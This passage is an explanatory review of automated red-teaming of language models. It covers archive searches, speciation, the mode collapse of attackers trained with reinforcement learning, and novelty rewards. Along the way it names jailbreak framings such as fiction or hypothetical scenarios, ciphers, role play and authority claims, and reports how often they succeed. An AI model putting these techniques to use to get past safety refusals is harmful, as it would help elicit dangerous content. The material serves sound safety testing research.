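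Toh and colleagues tested this on Llama 2-chat 7B, with 11 risk categories and the original ten attack styles. The success rate was 74%, compared with 54% for their version of Rainbow Teaming, a difference of 22 cells out of 110. Thirteen of those cells were in two categories, specialised advice, where success rose from 0% to 70%, and privacy, where it rose from 30% to 90%. Success did not change in five of the other nine categories.

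They also report greater diversity, measured partly with Shannon's evenness index:

E = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₁₁ ln p₁₁) / ln 11,

where pᵢ is the share of all successful prompts that fall in risk category i. The index is 1 when every category has the same number of successes, and it rose from 0.89 to 0.95. Filling two nearly empty categories raises the index automatically, so this is largely the same improvement measured again. The index gives no information about how much the prompts within a category differ.

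The number of remembered prompts seems to matter. Toh and colleagues found that after 1,000 iterations the success rate was 62% with two prompts, 65% with three and 49% with four. It's unclear why adding a fourth prompt lowered the rate so much, though chance may partly explain it.

They then asked GPT-4 to write variants of the 81 successful prompts, and 61% of the 271 variants worked. Only 36% of the privacy variants worked, although nine of the ten privacy cells had held a successful prompt. Some of the archive's successes may have depended on exact wording or a lucky response.

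Ferret, another method from 2024, has the mutator write several candidates in each iteration. A scoring function ranks them by how harmful they are likely to be and picks the top one. Ferret tests several scoring functions and favours a reward model, a model trained to predict human ratings. It reports a success rate of 95%, which it describes as a 46% improvement over Rainbow Teaming. Ranking can save iterations, but it also excludes prompts that would have worked in ways the scoring function fails to detect.

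These comparisons are hard to interpret because Rainbow Teaming's results vary so much between papers. Each row below gives the success rate without a system prompt where the paper specifies it.

| Source | Mutator | Target | Judge of success | Rainbow Teaming | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samvelyan and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2-chat 7B | Llama Guard | 95% | |
| Toh and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Llama 2-chat 7B | Llama Guard 2 | 54% | 74% |
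| Dang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Guard 3 8B | 36–47% | 82–90% (best prompt per cell) |

The first two rows have the same target, and the original Rainbow Teaming did better than the method meant to improve on it. Toh and colleagues say they could not reproduce the original results, mainly because their mutator was a tenth of the size. A memory may therefore help most when the mutator is weak. Neither paper tests whether the improvements persist with a strong one.

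### What the axes are

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) builds attacks from parts instead of having a language model rewrite text. Each attack has a main strategy, an optional second strategy, an encoding and a persona. The six strategies include role play, claims of authority and hypothetical framing. The six encodings are plain text and five ways of disguising it, such as a simple letter cipher. The program mutates an attack by swapping a part or mixing the parts of two attacks, then assembles the prompt from templates. The archive has three axes, which are the main strategy, the encoding and the prompt length. Length is divided into six ranges, so there are 216 cells.

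The style labels in Mitra's archive are certain to be correct, unlike those in Rainbow Teaming's, because the program builds each prompt from its strategy and encoding. The archive has no axis for a prompt's second strategy, so the program files a prompt that combines a hypothetical scenario with role play under whichever of the two is the main strategy. The search is limited to combinations of the templates, and there are only 36 pairs of main strategy and encoding.

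The search filled 36 of the 216 cells (17%), and coverage stopped growing after about 20 of the 30 generations. Mitra takes this as a sign that the budget was sufficient, but most of the remaining cells may have been unreachable. Every attack carried the same short placeholder request, so its length depended mainly on the template and encoding, and many combinations of template, encoding and length may be impossible to build.

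Mitra's judge searches for refusal phrases and scores a refusal 0, an ambiguous response 0.4 and compliance 1. Several of the best attacks have a fitness of 0.8, a value listed in the settings but missing from the explanation of the scores. In a manual check of 50 responses, the judge misclassified about 12%, mostly by counting ambiguous responses as refusals. The placeholder was a request for help with something harmful but unspecified, so even a correctly scored success shows that the target did not refuse, but not that it would give dangerous information.

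*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used the same six strategies and six encodings but chose harm category as the third axis, with specific requests from HarmBench. A language model judged whether each response was a refusal, whether it was harmful and whether it was relevant. A harmful and relevant response scored 1, a harmful but irrelevant one 0.7, a relevant but harmless one 0.3, and a refusal 0. This score is better suited to finding harm than a list of refusal phrases. The same judge scored the attacks when the researchers replayed them on other models, so the scores are consistent, but any errors the judge made in the search would also affect the test.

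Another way to vary the prompts is to change who appears to be writing them. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) adds personas to the mutation step, such as an expert in attacking AI systems or an ordinary user. These describe the supposed author of the prompt, not a character for the target to play. A further version generates new personas to suit each starting prompt. In its abstract, *PersonaTeaming* reports success rates up to 144.1% higher than RainbowPlus, with prompt diversity maintained. This best-case figure must be a relative increase, such as a rise from 20% to 49%.

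A persona can guide the mutator without being an axis of the archive, and may lead it to write prompts it would not otherwise write. If the persona is also an axis, like the user's manner in the flattery grid, the developer can compare how the target responds to different people.

### How ToxSearch-S forms species

Dang and colleagues list the need to define axes by hand as a limitation of RainbowPlus. The search can instead form groups as it runs. Evolutionary algorithms have long done this through speciation, in which similar candidates form a species and compete mainly with each other. In *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, Shelar and Desell (2026) added speciation to ToxSearch, their earlier search for prompts that lead a model to write toxic text, and named the new version ToxSearch-S. A prompt's fitness is the toxicity score that Google's Perspective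 API, a moderation service, gives the target model's response, reduced by 15% if the response is a refusal.

The algorithm needs a distance between prompts. For prompts u and v, it uses

d(u, v) = 0.7 × (1 − cos(u, v))/2 + 0.3 × ‖s(u) − s(v)‖/√8.

The first term compares the prompts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The cosine similarity, cos(u, v), is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The second term compares the responses by their eight Perspective scores, such as toxicity.

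Suppose two prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so the text part of their distance is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. If the normalised difference between their responses is 0.3, the total distance is 0.14 + 0.09 = 0.23, and they are close enough to share a species under a limit of 0.25. A second pair with the same text similarity but a response difference of 0.6 has a total distance of 0.32, which is over the limit.

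A species then develops as follows:

1. The fittest member of each species is its leader. The algorithm compares a new prompt with every leader and adds it to the nearest species if the distance is below 0.25. If the new prompt is fitter than the leader, it becomes the leader.
2. If no leader is close enough, the prompt goes into a reserve, which holds up to 500 outliers. From time to time the algorithm groups these by the same rule, so several similar outliers can start a new species.
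3. If two leaders come within 0.25 of each other, their species merge, and the fitter leader takes over.
4. A species can have at most 25 members. When it exceeds this limit, the algorithm keeps the fittest 25 and moves the others to storage.
5. If a species supplies parents seven times without improving its best score, the algorithm freezes it. Its prompts remain in the results but no longer produce offspring while other species are active.
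6. The algorithm removes species with fewer than five members.

The leader of a species plays much the same role as the elite of a cell, but the boundaries of the species move whenever it gets a new leader. Freezing a species that has stopped improving avoids spending more trials on it. The reserve protects unusual prompts that have no similar prompts yet.

In a first test with five runs of 50 generations, Shelar and Desell reported a peak toxicity of 0.73 with species and 0.47 without. Their *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a later comparison that used seven runs and gave each method about 1,000 evaluations. The advantage did not recur. The median peak toxicity was lowest for ToxSearch-S, the version with species, higher for the original ToxSearch and highest for RainbowPlus, though the differences were not significant. The results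 may have changed because the first test matched the number of generations instead of the number of evaluations, or because there were few runs.

The later comparison also measured diversity in two ways, which favoured different methods. Among the 50 most toxic prompts from each run, those from RainbowPlus were further apart on average, but those from ToxSearch-S formed more clusters. These results are compatible because fifty evenly scattered prompts have a high average distance and no clusters, while ten tight groups of five form ten clusters and may have a lower average distance. Counting clusters of similar embeddings also suits ToxSearch-S, which builds its species largely from similar embeddings. Neither result shows which search found more kinds of attack.

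### How the definition of similarity shapes the groups

Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, studied what happens when the distance and the grouping rule change. They left the responses out of the distance and judged compatibility from the text of the prompts alone, in two ways. One was the embedding distance. The other used a model that estimates whether one sentence implies another. If P(u → v) is its score for "u implies v", the distance is

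d(u, v) = 1 − [P(u → v) + P(v → u)]/2,

which is small only if each prompt seems to imply the other.

They combined each distance with two grouping rules. One is a leader rule like that of ToxSearch-S, but with a stricter limit of 0.10, and two nearby outliers are enough to start a species. The other, incremental DBSCAN, has no leaders. A prompt becomes a core point if it has enough neighbours within the limit, and neighbouring core points belong to the same species. If A is close to B and B is close to C, all three can join the same species even if A and C have little in common. This version also doesn't limit species size, though species still freeze when they stop improving.

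Shelar and Desell first grouped 3,139 prompts from earlier runs. With embeddings, incremental DBSCAN formed 167 species, and only 1.7% of their members were off topic. With the implication model, it formed ten species, one of which contained 96% of all the prompts assigned to a species, and about 81% of members were off topic. The leader rule avoided this with both distances because it requires every member of a species to be close to the same prompt.

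They then ran each of the four combinations of grouping rule and distance ten times, with 2,000 evaluations per run. Fitness was OpenAI's moderation score for illicit content, so the values can't be compared with the earlier toxicity scores. The median score of the best 50 prompts was 0.80 for both versions of incremental DBSCAN, 0.69 and 0.63 for the two versions of the leader rule, and 0.60 for a search without species. The 95% intervals for the difference between the two grouping rules included zero with both distances, so the ranking of the two rules is uncertain.

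One of the two joint winners usually ended with only two species, one of which held nearly all the prompts that belonged to a species. Many of this winner's best prompts were paraphrases of a few starting requests about hacking and fraud. The other winner, which used embeddings, had high-scoring species across many topics. A search can therefore score just as well with hardly any variety. Even many species do not guarantee variety among the best prompts, whose diversity fell during the search in all four combinations.

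### Predefined or discovered categories?

Shelar and Desell argue that a fixed archive has no place for contexts its designer didn't think of. In the flattery example, a fixed grid would at best put the cooking photographs under the wrong label. ToxSearch-S discovers its categories during the search, so a group of cooking messages could form a species. But the search would still have to produce such messages, and an attacker that starts from poems and proofs may never do so.

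Discovered groups also depend on the choice of embedding model, distance limit and grouping rule, though they are less visible choices than the labels on a grid. The incremental speciation experiments show how much these choices can change the result. When Shelar and Desell spread the same search over four parallel workers, it ended with significantly more species, but peak toxicity did not change reliably. A developer who compared only the number of species could wrongly conclude that a target has more weaknesses when the extra species came from a faster computer set-up.

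Interpreting the species also takes work. To check whether they were coherent, Shelar and Desell traced prompts back to the topics of the starting set and manually reviewed 1,492 unclear cases. The most coherent species followed topics, which a designer could have listed in advance. Prompts that use the same trick on a poem and a business plan might be put in different species because their topics differ. Text similarity is therefore a weak way to discover new tricks, as opposed to new topics.

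A fixed grid makes it easier to compare models. If a developer searches two targets with the same axes, judge and budget, they can compare the results cell by cell, and an empty cell at least shows that the search found nothing there. Species have no natural equivalent of an empty cell. They can also change between runs on the same target. Shelar and Desell found that the main themes among the most toxic species rarely repeated across the 21 runs with one or more workers.

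A developer could combine the two approaches by running a search without a grid, reading the groups it finds, and adding the useful ones as grid rows for later searches on every model. The cooking photographs would then have their own row, and later searches would have to test each target on it. A person would still have to recognise what the members of a group have in common, and none of these studies tests whether species reveal kinds of attack that a well-designed grid would miss.

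## Why do trained attackers converge on a few attacks?

The archive methods described so far use language models without further training. A developer can also train the attacker to elicit the behaviour. This can raise the success rate several times over, but the attacker often ends up writing variations on a few attacks, even though others would also work. Researchers call this mode collapse, where a mode is a peak in the distribution of the attacker's outputs. The causes are the training goal, the limited number of samples, and habits the language model had before this training.

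### How reinforcement learning trains an attacker

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. For flattery, one round of training looks like this:

1. The attacker receives a topic, such as business plans, and writes a group of messages, say 16.
2. The target responds to each message.
3. The judge gives each response a 1 if it is flattery and a 0 if it isn't. This score is the attacker's reward.
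4. The training algorithm adjusts the attacker so that messages with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest become less likely.
5. The updated attacker writes new messages, and the cycle repeats.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm in most of the recent studies, measures "above average" within each group. A message with reward r has the advantage

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

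If 4 of the 16 messages work, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 fail or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group.

An attacker trained only on reward may drift into gibberish that scores well. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the common remedy, which is to penalise the attacker for moving away from a reference model that writes natural language. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used the same penalty to stop the attacker from converging on a single successful message.

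### Why even perfect training gives a narrow attacker

Let π(x) be the probability that the trained attacker writes message x, π₀(x) the probability that the reference model writes it, and R(x) the expected reward. With a judge that gives only 0 or 1, R(x) is the elicitation rate of x. The training tries to maximise

Σ π(x) R(x) − λ Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/π₀(x)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the attacker's output distribution matches the reference model's and grows as the two distributions become more different. The weight λ sets how heavily this divergence is penalised.

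The probabilities must add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one message to another can't improve the total, so the derivative with respect to π(x) must have the same value c for every message:

R(x) − λ [ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) + 1] = c.

Solving for π(x) gives

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) · e^(R(x)/λ).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the same derivation with a Lagrange multiplier. For any two messages a and b, the normalising constant cancels:

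π*(a)/π*(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] · e^((R(a) − R(b))/λ).

Suppose the attacker can write as a nervous user or a boastful user, and starts out doing each equally often. Messages from nervous users elicit flattery 80% of the time, and messages from boastful users 60%. With λ = 0.05, the ratio of nervous to boastful messages after training is e^(0.20/0.05) = e⁴ ≈ 55. The trained attacker therefore writes as a nervous user 98.2% of the time, although the boastful style works in most attempts. With λ = 0.2 the ratio would be only 2.7, and with λ = 0.01 it would be about 485 million.

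GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this ratio to argue that the objective itself causes collapse, whichever algorithm optimises it, because linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. They also point out that when two outputs have equal rewards, the exponential equals 1, so the attacker produces them in the same ratio as the reference model does, however small λ is. If the reference model writes nervous users 20 times as often as boastful ones, the boastful style needs a success rate 15 percentage points higher (0.05 × ln 20) to become equally common.

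*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula: the penalty provably prevents mode collapse, because every output that the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero. Both conclusions are correct under their own definitions. But a style with a probability of one in 485 million will almost certainly not appear in a search of a few thousand messages, so the guarantee has little practical value when λ is small. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to the reward term and argues that the KL penalty only counteracts it.

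The two-style example simplifies by treating each style as a single output with one success rate and by assuming that training reaches the optimum. Its λ isn't directly comparable with the penalty weights in GRPO experiments, because GRPO rescales the rewards. A real attacker may also be unable to represent the ideal mixture. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that in this case a small penalty pushes the model towards a few outputs that reliably succeed, because a narrow distribution is easier to reach than the ideal one.

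### How limited sampling narrows it further

The derivation assumes that training knows the success rate of every possible message. In practice it only knows about the messages the attacker happened to write. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, analyse what this does under GRPO when several solutions to a problem are equally good. A solution with probability π appears on average Kπ times in a group of K samples, so common solutions receive more of the upward adjustment. They become more common still, and the gap widens. A rare solution appears at least once with probability

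1 − (1 − π)^K.

With π = 0.018 and K = 16, about 25% of groups contain at least one attack in the boastful style. In the other three-quarters, the attacker gets no evidence that the style works, while it continues to be rewarded for the nervous style. Once the boastful style's probability falls low enough, the attacker effectively stops using it.

Lochab and colleagues checked this in a toy problem with three correct outputs, where they could observe every probability exactly. When one output started slightly more likely than the others, it ended up with nearly all the probability. When all three started equally likely, chance determined which one came to dominate. They left out the KL penalty, so nothing counteracted the collapse.

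*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) disagrees with part of this account. In its analysis, GRPO keeps the proportions among correct answers constant on average, but nothing corrects random drift between batches. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares the effect to genetic drift, in which a small population loses gene variants by chance. The random fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size, so halving them takes groups four times as large. Both papers analyse models that solve reasoning problems. An attacker's styles usually differ in success, so training pulls it towards the best style in addition to any drift.

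### Early observations

Perez and colleagues at DeepMind and New York University reported this narrowing in 2022. They trained an attacker to write questions that elicit offensive language from a chatbot based on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. Before training, the attacker wrote half a million questions, of which 3.7% elicited an offensive reply. After reinforcement learning with the weakest KL penalty they tested, over 40% did, but 78% of the questions contained the same word because the attacker had settled on one pattern of question. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and as effective as those that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset. Strengthening the penalty therefore made the attacks more varied but less successful, as the formula predicts.

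*Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) tested the effect of a reward for variety by removing it. Without the reward, the attacker collapsed onto a very narrow set of prompts, both when it tried to elicit toxic text from one target and when it tried to elicit false statements from another. Some of its prompts against GPT-2-xl just repeated the same two words. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) still describes this collapse as the expected result of training an attacker only to maximise toxicity.

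### AdvGRPO: training the attacker and the target together

An attacker might stay varied if the target keeps learning to refuse its attacks. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft tried this in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, using a method they call AdvGRPO. They first trained the attacker against a fixed target, then alternated between updating the attacker and the target, ten steps at a time. The target earned rewards for resisting attacks and for helping with harmless requests.

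The attackers became very effective. One based on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, raised its success rate against GPT-4.1 from 23% to 79% with single messages, on held-out requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. But Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the attacks narrowed to a few framings. Nearly all the samples they read from an attacker trained against GPT-4.1 presented the harmful request as research for a thriller or crime novel, and only the phrasing varied. Two methods that kept the attacker's word choice more random didn't produce different strategies, so randomness in individual words is a poor sign of variety in attacks.

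Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that training against too few kinds of attack also limited the target's defences. The share of successful attacks on the trained target fell from 24% to 2% on one benchmark, but only from 39% to 24% on DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts that people had shared online.

Their evidence for the narrowing itself is limited. They show that the randomness of the attacker's word choice fell during training, but they measured how much attacks differ only for trained attackers, not for an untrained one. Part of the attacker's reward also came from following a strategy described in its instructions, which could have contributed to the narrowing.

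### How much variety three runs lost

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tried to reproduce the result with a clearer measure. Tava, who also works at Microsoft, used the same Qwen2.5-14B attacker but described no strategies in its instructions and rewarded it only for success. The target was Phi-4-mini, a small open model, and a HarmBench classifier was the judge. In each round, the attacker was updated twice and the target once. For each of its updates, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 AdvBench requests. Tava ran the experiment with three random seeds, for 12 rounds each.

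The measure is attack diversity retention (ADR). After each update, the attacker writes eight attacks for each of 26 separate requests. For each request b, Tava calculates the average distance between the embeddings of those attacks, d_b, and compares the total with that of the untrained attacker:

ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0),

where u is the number of updates so far. An ADR of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as before training. In the second run, for example, the average distance between attacks on the same request fell from 0.228 to 0.137 by the last update, giving an ADR of 0.60. Because the measure compares attacks on the same request, differences in topic don't count as variety.

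Tava took fresh samples after the last round to check the results. First-attempt success is the share of requests for which the first of the eight attacks worked against the original target.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| ADR after matching for length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First-attempt success, before and after training | 4% → 85% | 0% → 58% | 0% → 77% |
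| Hypothetical framing as a share of successful training attacks at the last update | 79% | 63% | 32% |

The attackers lost 37% to 39% of their initial spread while becoming much more successful. The decline was uneven. In run 1, ADR rose to 1.41 after one update and stayed above 1 for eight updates, and in run 2 it reached 1.66 after the second update. No run met Tava's criterion for a loss of diversity, a 95% confidence interval entirely below 0.75, at the checks after rounds 4 and 8. Researchers who stopped after a few updates could have concluded that training makes attacks more varied. The early values are noisy, perhaps because the attacker had so few successes to learn from. Its median success rate over the first three updates was about 4%.

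Part of the measured loss of diversity comes from attacks getting longer. By the end of training they were 1.2 to 2.1 times as long as at the start, and longer texts tended to have more similar embeddings even before training. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the loss shrank to about 30%. This correction is incomplete, because in two runs almost all the later attacks fell into the longest length band, which had no upper limit.

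The kinds of successful attack also changed. Tava's program labelled each successful attack with the closest of seven descriptions. Hypothetical framing, which presents the request as fiction or a thought experiment, grew from 0% of successes before training to 14% over the first three updates and 63% over the last three. The 0% comes from only 20 successes, so the untrained attacker may well have occasionally succeeded with this framing. In run 3, the successes were spread over four kinds of attack, but ADR fell as far as in the other runs. Attacks can evidently become more alike within each kind while the mix of kinds stays fairly even.

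An attack's share of successes can fall even as its number of successes rises. Format transformation, which asks for the content as a translation, list or piece of code, fell from 53% of successes over the first three updates to 16% over the last three. But total successes rose from 541 to 5,616 out of the same number of attempts, so successful format transformations rose from about 290 to about 880. Successful role play also became more frequent. Only claims of authority declined, from about four successes to at most two. The trained attacker therefore produced more successes than the untrained one in nearly every category, though the categories are too broad to show which specific tricks disappeared.

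Tava reports other weaknesses. The researchers decided to stop the runs after seeing intermediate results already below 0.75, which makes the final intervals look more certain than they are. No person checked the judge's decisions or the labels, and all three runs used the same 26 test requests.

### Where in the training loop does the narrowing start?

In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava tested six possible causes. One new run repeated the earlier set-up, a second kept the target fixed, and a third halved the attacker's learning rate. Tava also reanalysed the 72 attacker updates from the earlier study.

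| Possible cause | Finding | Tava's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The target learns to refuse most attacks, so few remain | The attacker narrowed sooner when the target was fixed | Not required, and target updates may delay narrowing |
| Some attacks simply work better than others | Attacks similar to earlier winners succeeded 10 to 14 percentage points more often | Present in every run, origin unknown |
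| Rewarding successful attacks makes them more common | Successful attacks were less varied than all attacks in each of the 72 earlier updates | Fits the data, but not tested directly |
| Each update uses at most 512 attacks, which may be unrepresentative | The selected attacks closely resembled the full set | Ruled out |
| A few very large updates push the attacker into a corner | The run with half the learning rate had only small updates and still narrowed | Ruled out as the main cause |
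| The measure reacts to something other than variety | Greater length explains part of the fall in ADR | A partial explanation |

After 12 attacker updates, ADR was 0.496 with the fixed target and 0.891 with the target that kept learning. By update 24 the two were nearly equal, at 0.519 and 0.552. The run with half the learning rate had an ADR of 0.995 and then 0.705, but its attacks were less successful. The fixed target is the more relevant case for mapping a finished model, because a finished model doesn't change during the search.

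Tava's preferred explanation is that some attacks start with an advantage and training reinforces it. Over updates 2 to 12, an attack whose closest match from the previous round had succeeded did so 13 to 14 percentage points more often than other attacks. This difference was about the same whether the target was fixed or had just been updated. If training rewards whatever succeeds, it will produce more attacks like the successful ones, and the next round will start from a narrower set.

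Near the end of the run with a learning target, 83% to 88% of the attacks began with the same four words. Those attacks succeeded 62% of the time, while attacks with other openings succeeded 52% of the time. So an attacker can nearly abandon alternatives that still work about half the time, like the boastful style in the two-style example. Some of the ten-point gap may be a result of the narrowing rather than a cause of it, because an attacker that constantly practises one pattern may get better at it.

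Each of the three new set-ups had only one run, all with the same random seed, so differences between them could be due to chance. The runs with a fixed and a learning target had identical settings until the first target update, yet by then their ADR already differed by 0.16. The fixed-target run also happened to begin with two very large updates, which may have given it an early advantage. Tava planned only the first 12 updates, so the results after that are exploratory.

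Only one classifier judged success, so the advantage of winning attacks could come from the classifier's biases instead of a weakness in the target. All the distances came from one embedding model. Each target update was only about 12 optimisation steps, and more thorough training might have a different effect. Most importantly, Tava never changed the reward, which would test the explanation directly. In the earlier runs, the kinds of attack that were over-represented among winners did not reliably become more common in the next round.

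### Habits the language model already had

Rainbow Teaming and its successors don't train the mutator, so the reward doesn't change its parameters. But the mutator is usually a chat model that has already been trained on human preferences. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that helps explain the effect of this training. People who compare two responses tend to prefer the one to which a language model without such training assigns a higher probability, even when both are equally correct. This preference for familiar text is called typicality bias.

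The earlier formula shows how a mild bias can have a large effect. Suppose that raters value two messages equally but give a bonus of a · ln π₀(x) for familiarity. Putting this into R(x) gives

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x)^(1 + a/λ).

If the original model opens a message with an anxious student 60% of the time and with a retired engineer 40% of the time, the ratio is 1.5. With the invented values a = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, the ratio becomes 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6, and the student appears in 88% of messages. A perfectly accurate model of the raters' preferences would not fix this, because the preferences themselves are biased.

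Related work reviewed in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) also points to this stage of training. Liu found that training on example responses preserved variety, while a common form of preference training reduced it. After that preference training, all of a model's sampled answers had essentially the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in a benchmark. But typicality bias isn't the only cause. Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's frequent use of lighthouses and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data. Other models repeat different elements, so changing the mutator may just replace one set of repeated elements with another.

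Asking a model to choose at random doesn't necessarily help. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt called for a choice with equal probabilities, models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts, the preferred option was over a million times (e¹⁴) as likely as the alternative. Raising the temperature makes sampling more random, but even a temperature of 2 would leave that ratio at about 1,100 to 1. A mutator told to invent a random user for each flattery message might therefore keep inventing the same one.

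Using several models as mutators may help less than hoped. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to open-ended requests. The 50 most similar responses to a request came from about eight different models on average, so different models often wrote nearly the same thing.

Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined three of the study's main results. They found that the responses didn't support the study's best-known example, that metaphors about time fall into just two clusters. They also criticise the study's comparison with responses to unrelated requests, since any two answers to the same request will have something in common. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and changing the prompt reliably increased variety. They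 leave open whether the hivemind is real. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* adds that some models are more varied than the data they should imitate.

These studies looked at stories, metaphors and survey-style choices, and none tested mutators in a search. The closest evidence from attacks is a warning by Perez and colleagues that an attacker's biases make it favour certain topics and groups of people. They generated hundreds of thousands of questions for this reason. A grid corrects for these biases along its axes, because the algorithm tells the mutator which cell to aim for. The mutator's habits can still affect everything the axes don't specify. For example, the cell for business plans and nervous users may contain only first-time founders who are about to meet an investor.

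### What a narrow attacker leaves off the map

Suppose the trained attacker from the two-style example now tests a new topic, wedding speeches. On this topic the target never flatters nervous users but flatters boastful ones 60% of the time. The attacker keeps its old habits and writes only 1.8% of its messages in the boastful style. The probability that 20 messages produce no flattery at all is

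(1 − 0.018 × 0.6)²⁰ ≈ 0.80.

The developer would then probably record that the target doesn't flatter people about wedding speeches. The untrained attacker, which uses both styles equally, would miss the flattery less than 0.1% of the time. In this case, training made the attacker more successful overall but far worse at finding this behaviour.

The attacker could learn that wedding speeches need a different style. But if all 16 messages in a group fail, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, so the group provides no training signal for changing style. Tava's follow-up is some evidence that habits carry over between topics, since attacks on different requests also became more alike and largely shared the same opening.

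The success rate does not reveal this convergence. By the end of Tava's first three runs, at least one of eight attacks worked on every test request, even though the attacks had lost over a third of their spread. Those requests all had a weakness that the favoured attacks could exploit. If only an abandoned style of attack elicits a behaviour, the results look the same as if the target never shows it. Repeating the search with the same starting model may not reveal the difference, because each new attacker begins with the same tendencies. If both searches miss the behaviour, they will appear to confirm that the target never shows it.

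## How can an attacker be kept varied without losing success?

The two most obvious controls on an attacker's variety are the KL penalty and the sampling temperature. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* tested both. A stronger penalty made the attacks more varied but less effective, as Perez and colleagues had found. A higher temperature also added variety, but even at 2.0 it added much less than the paper's new rewards did. Researchers have since tried changing the reward, the distribution the attacker aims for, the attacks it learns from, and the target.

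### Rewards for novelty

Curiosity-driven red teaming pays the attacker for writing something new. For a message x and the target's response y, the attacker's total reward is

R(y) − λ ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) − λ_E ln π(x) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x).

The first two terms are the judge's score and the KL penalty from ordinary training. The third is an entropy bonus, which is larger for messages that the attacker rarely writes. B₁ falls as the message shares more word sequences with earlier messages, and B₂ falls as its embedding gets closer to their embeddings. Both compare the message with everything the attacker has written during training. The hundredth message from a nervous poet therefore gets a much smaller bonus than the first, even if the target responds to both with flattery.

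The attacker was GPT-2, with 137 million parameters, and the main targets were three small models. When the task was to continue a film review, curiosity rewards made the attacks more varied without lowering their success. On the two models that follow instructions, success also rose, perhaps because exploring helped the attacker find attacks that ordinary training missed. The novelty terms reduced repeated wording, but the entropy bonus alone did not. Using all three together gave the most variety.

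Hong and colleagues also report 196 prompts that elicited toxic responses from Llama 2-chat 7B. Several of the published examples look like classifier errors. In one, the model tells a user that college football isn't a real activity, and the classifier gave this reply a 51% probability of being toxic. An attacker that must keep finding new prompts will also keep finding new classifier errors. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, later ran the same method against the same model with Llama Guard as the classifier, and none of the method's 10,000 prompts scored above 0.2 for toxicity.

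The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are also hard to set. If they are too high, novelty outweighs success, and Hong and colleagues say the right values may depend on the model and the task.

### Varied goals first, then varied styles

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) split the problem in two. They first had a language model produce thousands of goals, each with a yes-or-no question for a judge. For flattery, one goal might be to get praise for a business plan with no customers, and the question would be whether the response praises that plan. They then trained a single attacker to achieve whichever goal it received.

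An attacker can still use one trick for every goal. To prevent this, the attacker writes five attacks in a row for the same goal, with its earlier attempts in view. From the second attack on, it earns a diversity reward:

R_div = 1 − (similarity to the most similar earlier attack).

The full version of the method measures similarity only in style. The algorithm finds the directions in embedding space that distinguish the goals and removes them from each embedding before comparing. Suppose a nervous user shares a poem in one message and a business plan in another. With the topic removed, the two messages have nearly the same embeddings, so the second gets almost no credit for diversity.

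Beutel and colleagues multiply the rewards for success, diversity and brevity, so the attacker can't earn a high reward with attacks that lack diversity. An attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.05 for diversity gets 0.045 from those two terms, whereas averaging them would give 0.475.

They trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo, three times per method. Each attacker then wrote ten attacks for each of 654 held-out harmful goals, and the table gives the means. "Any violation" counts every response that OpenAI's moderation classifier flags, and "Specific goal met" counts only responses that meet the goal the attacker received.

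| Training | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Any violation | Specific goal met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation score only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% | 0% |
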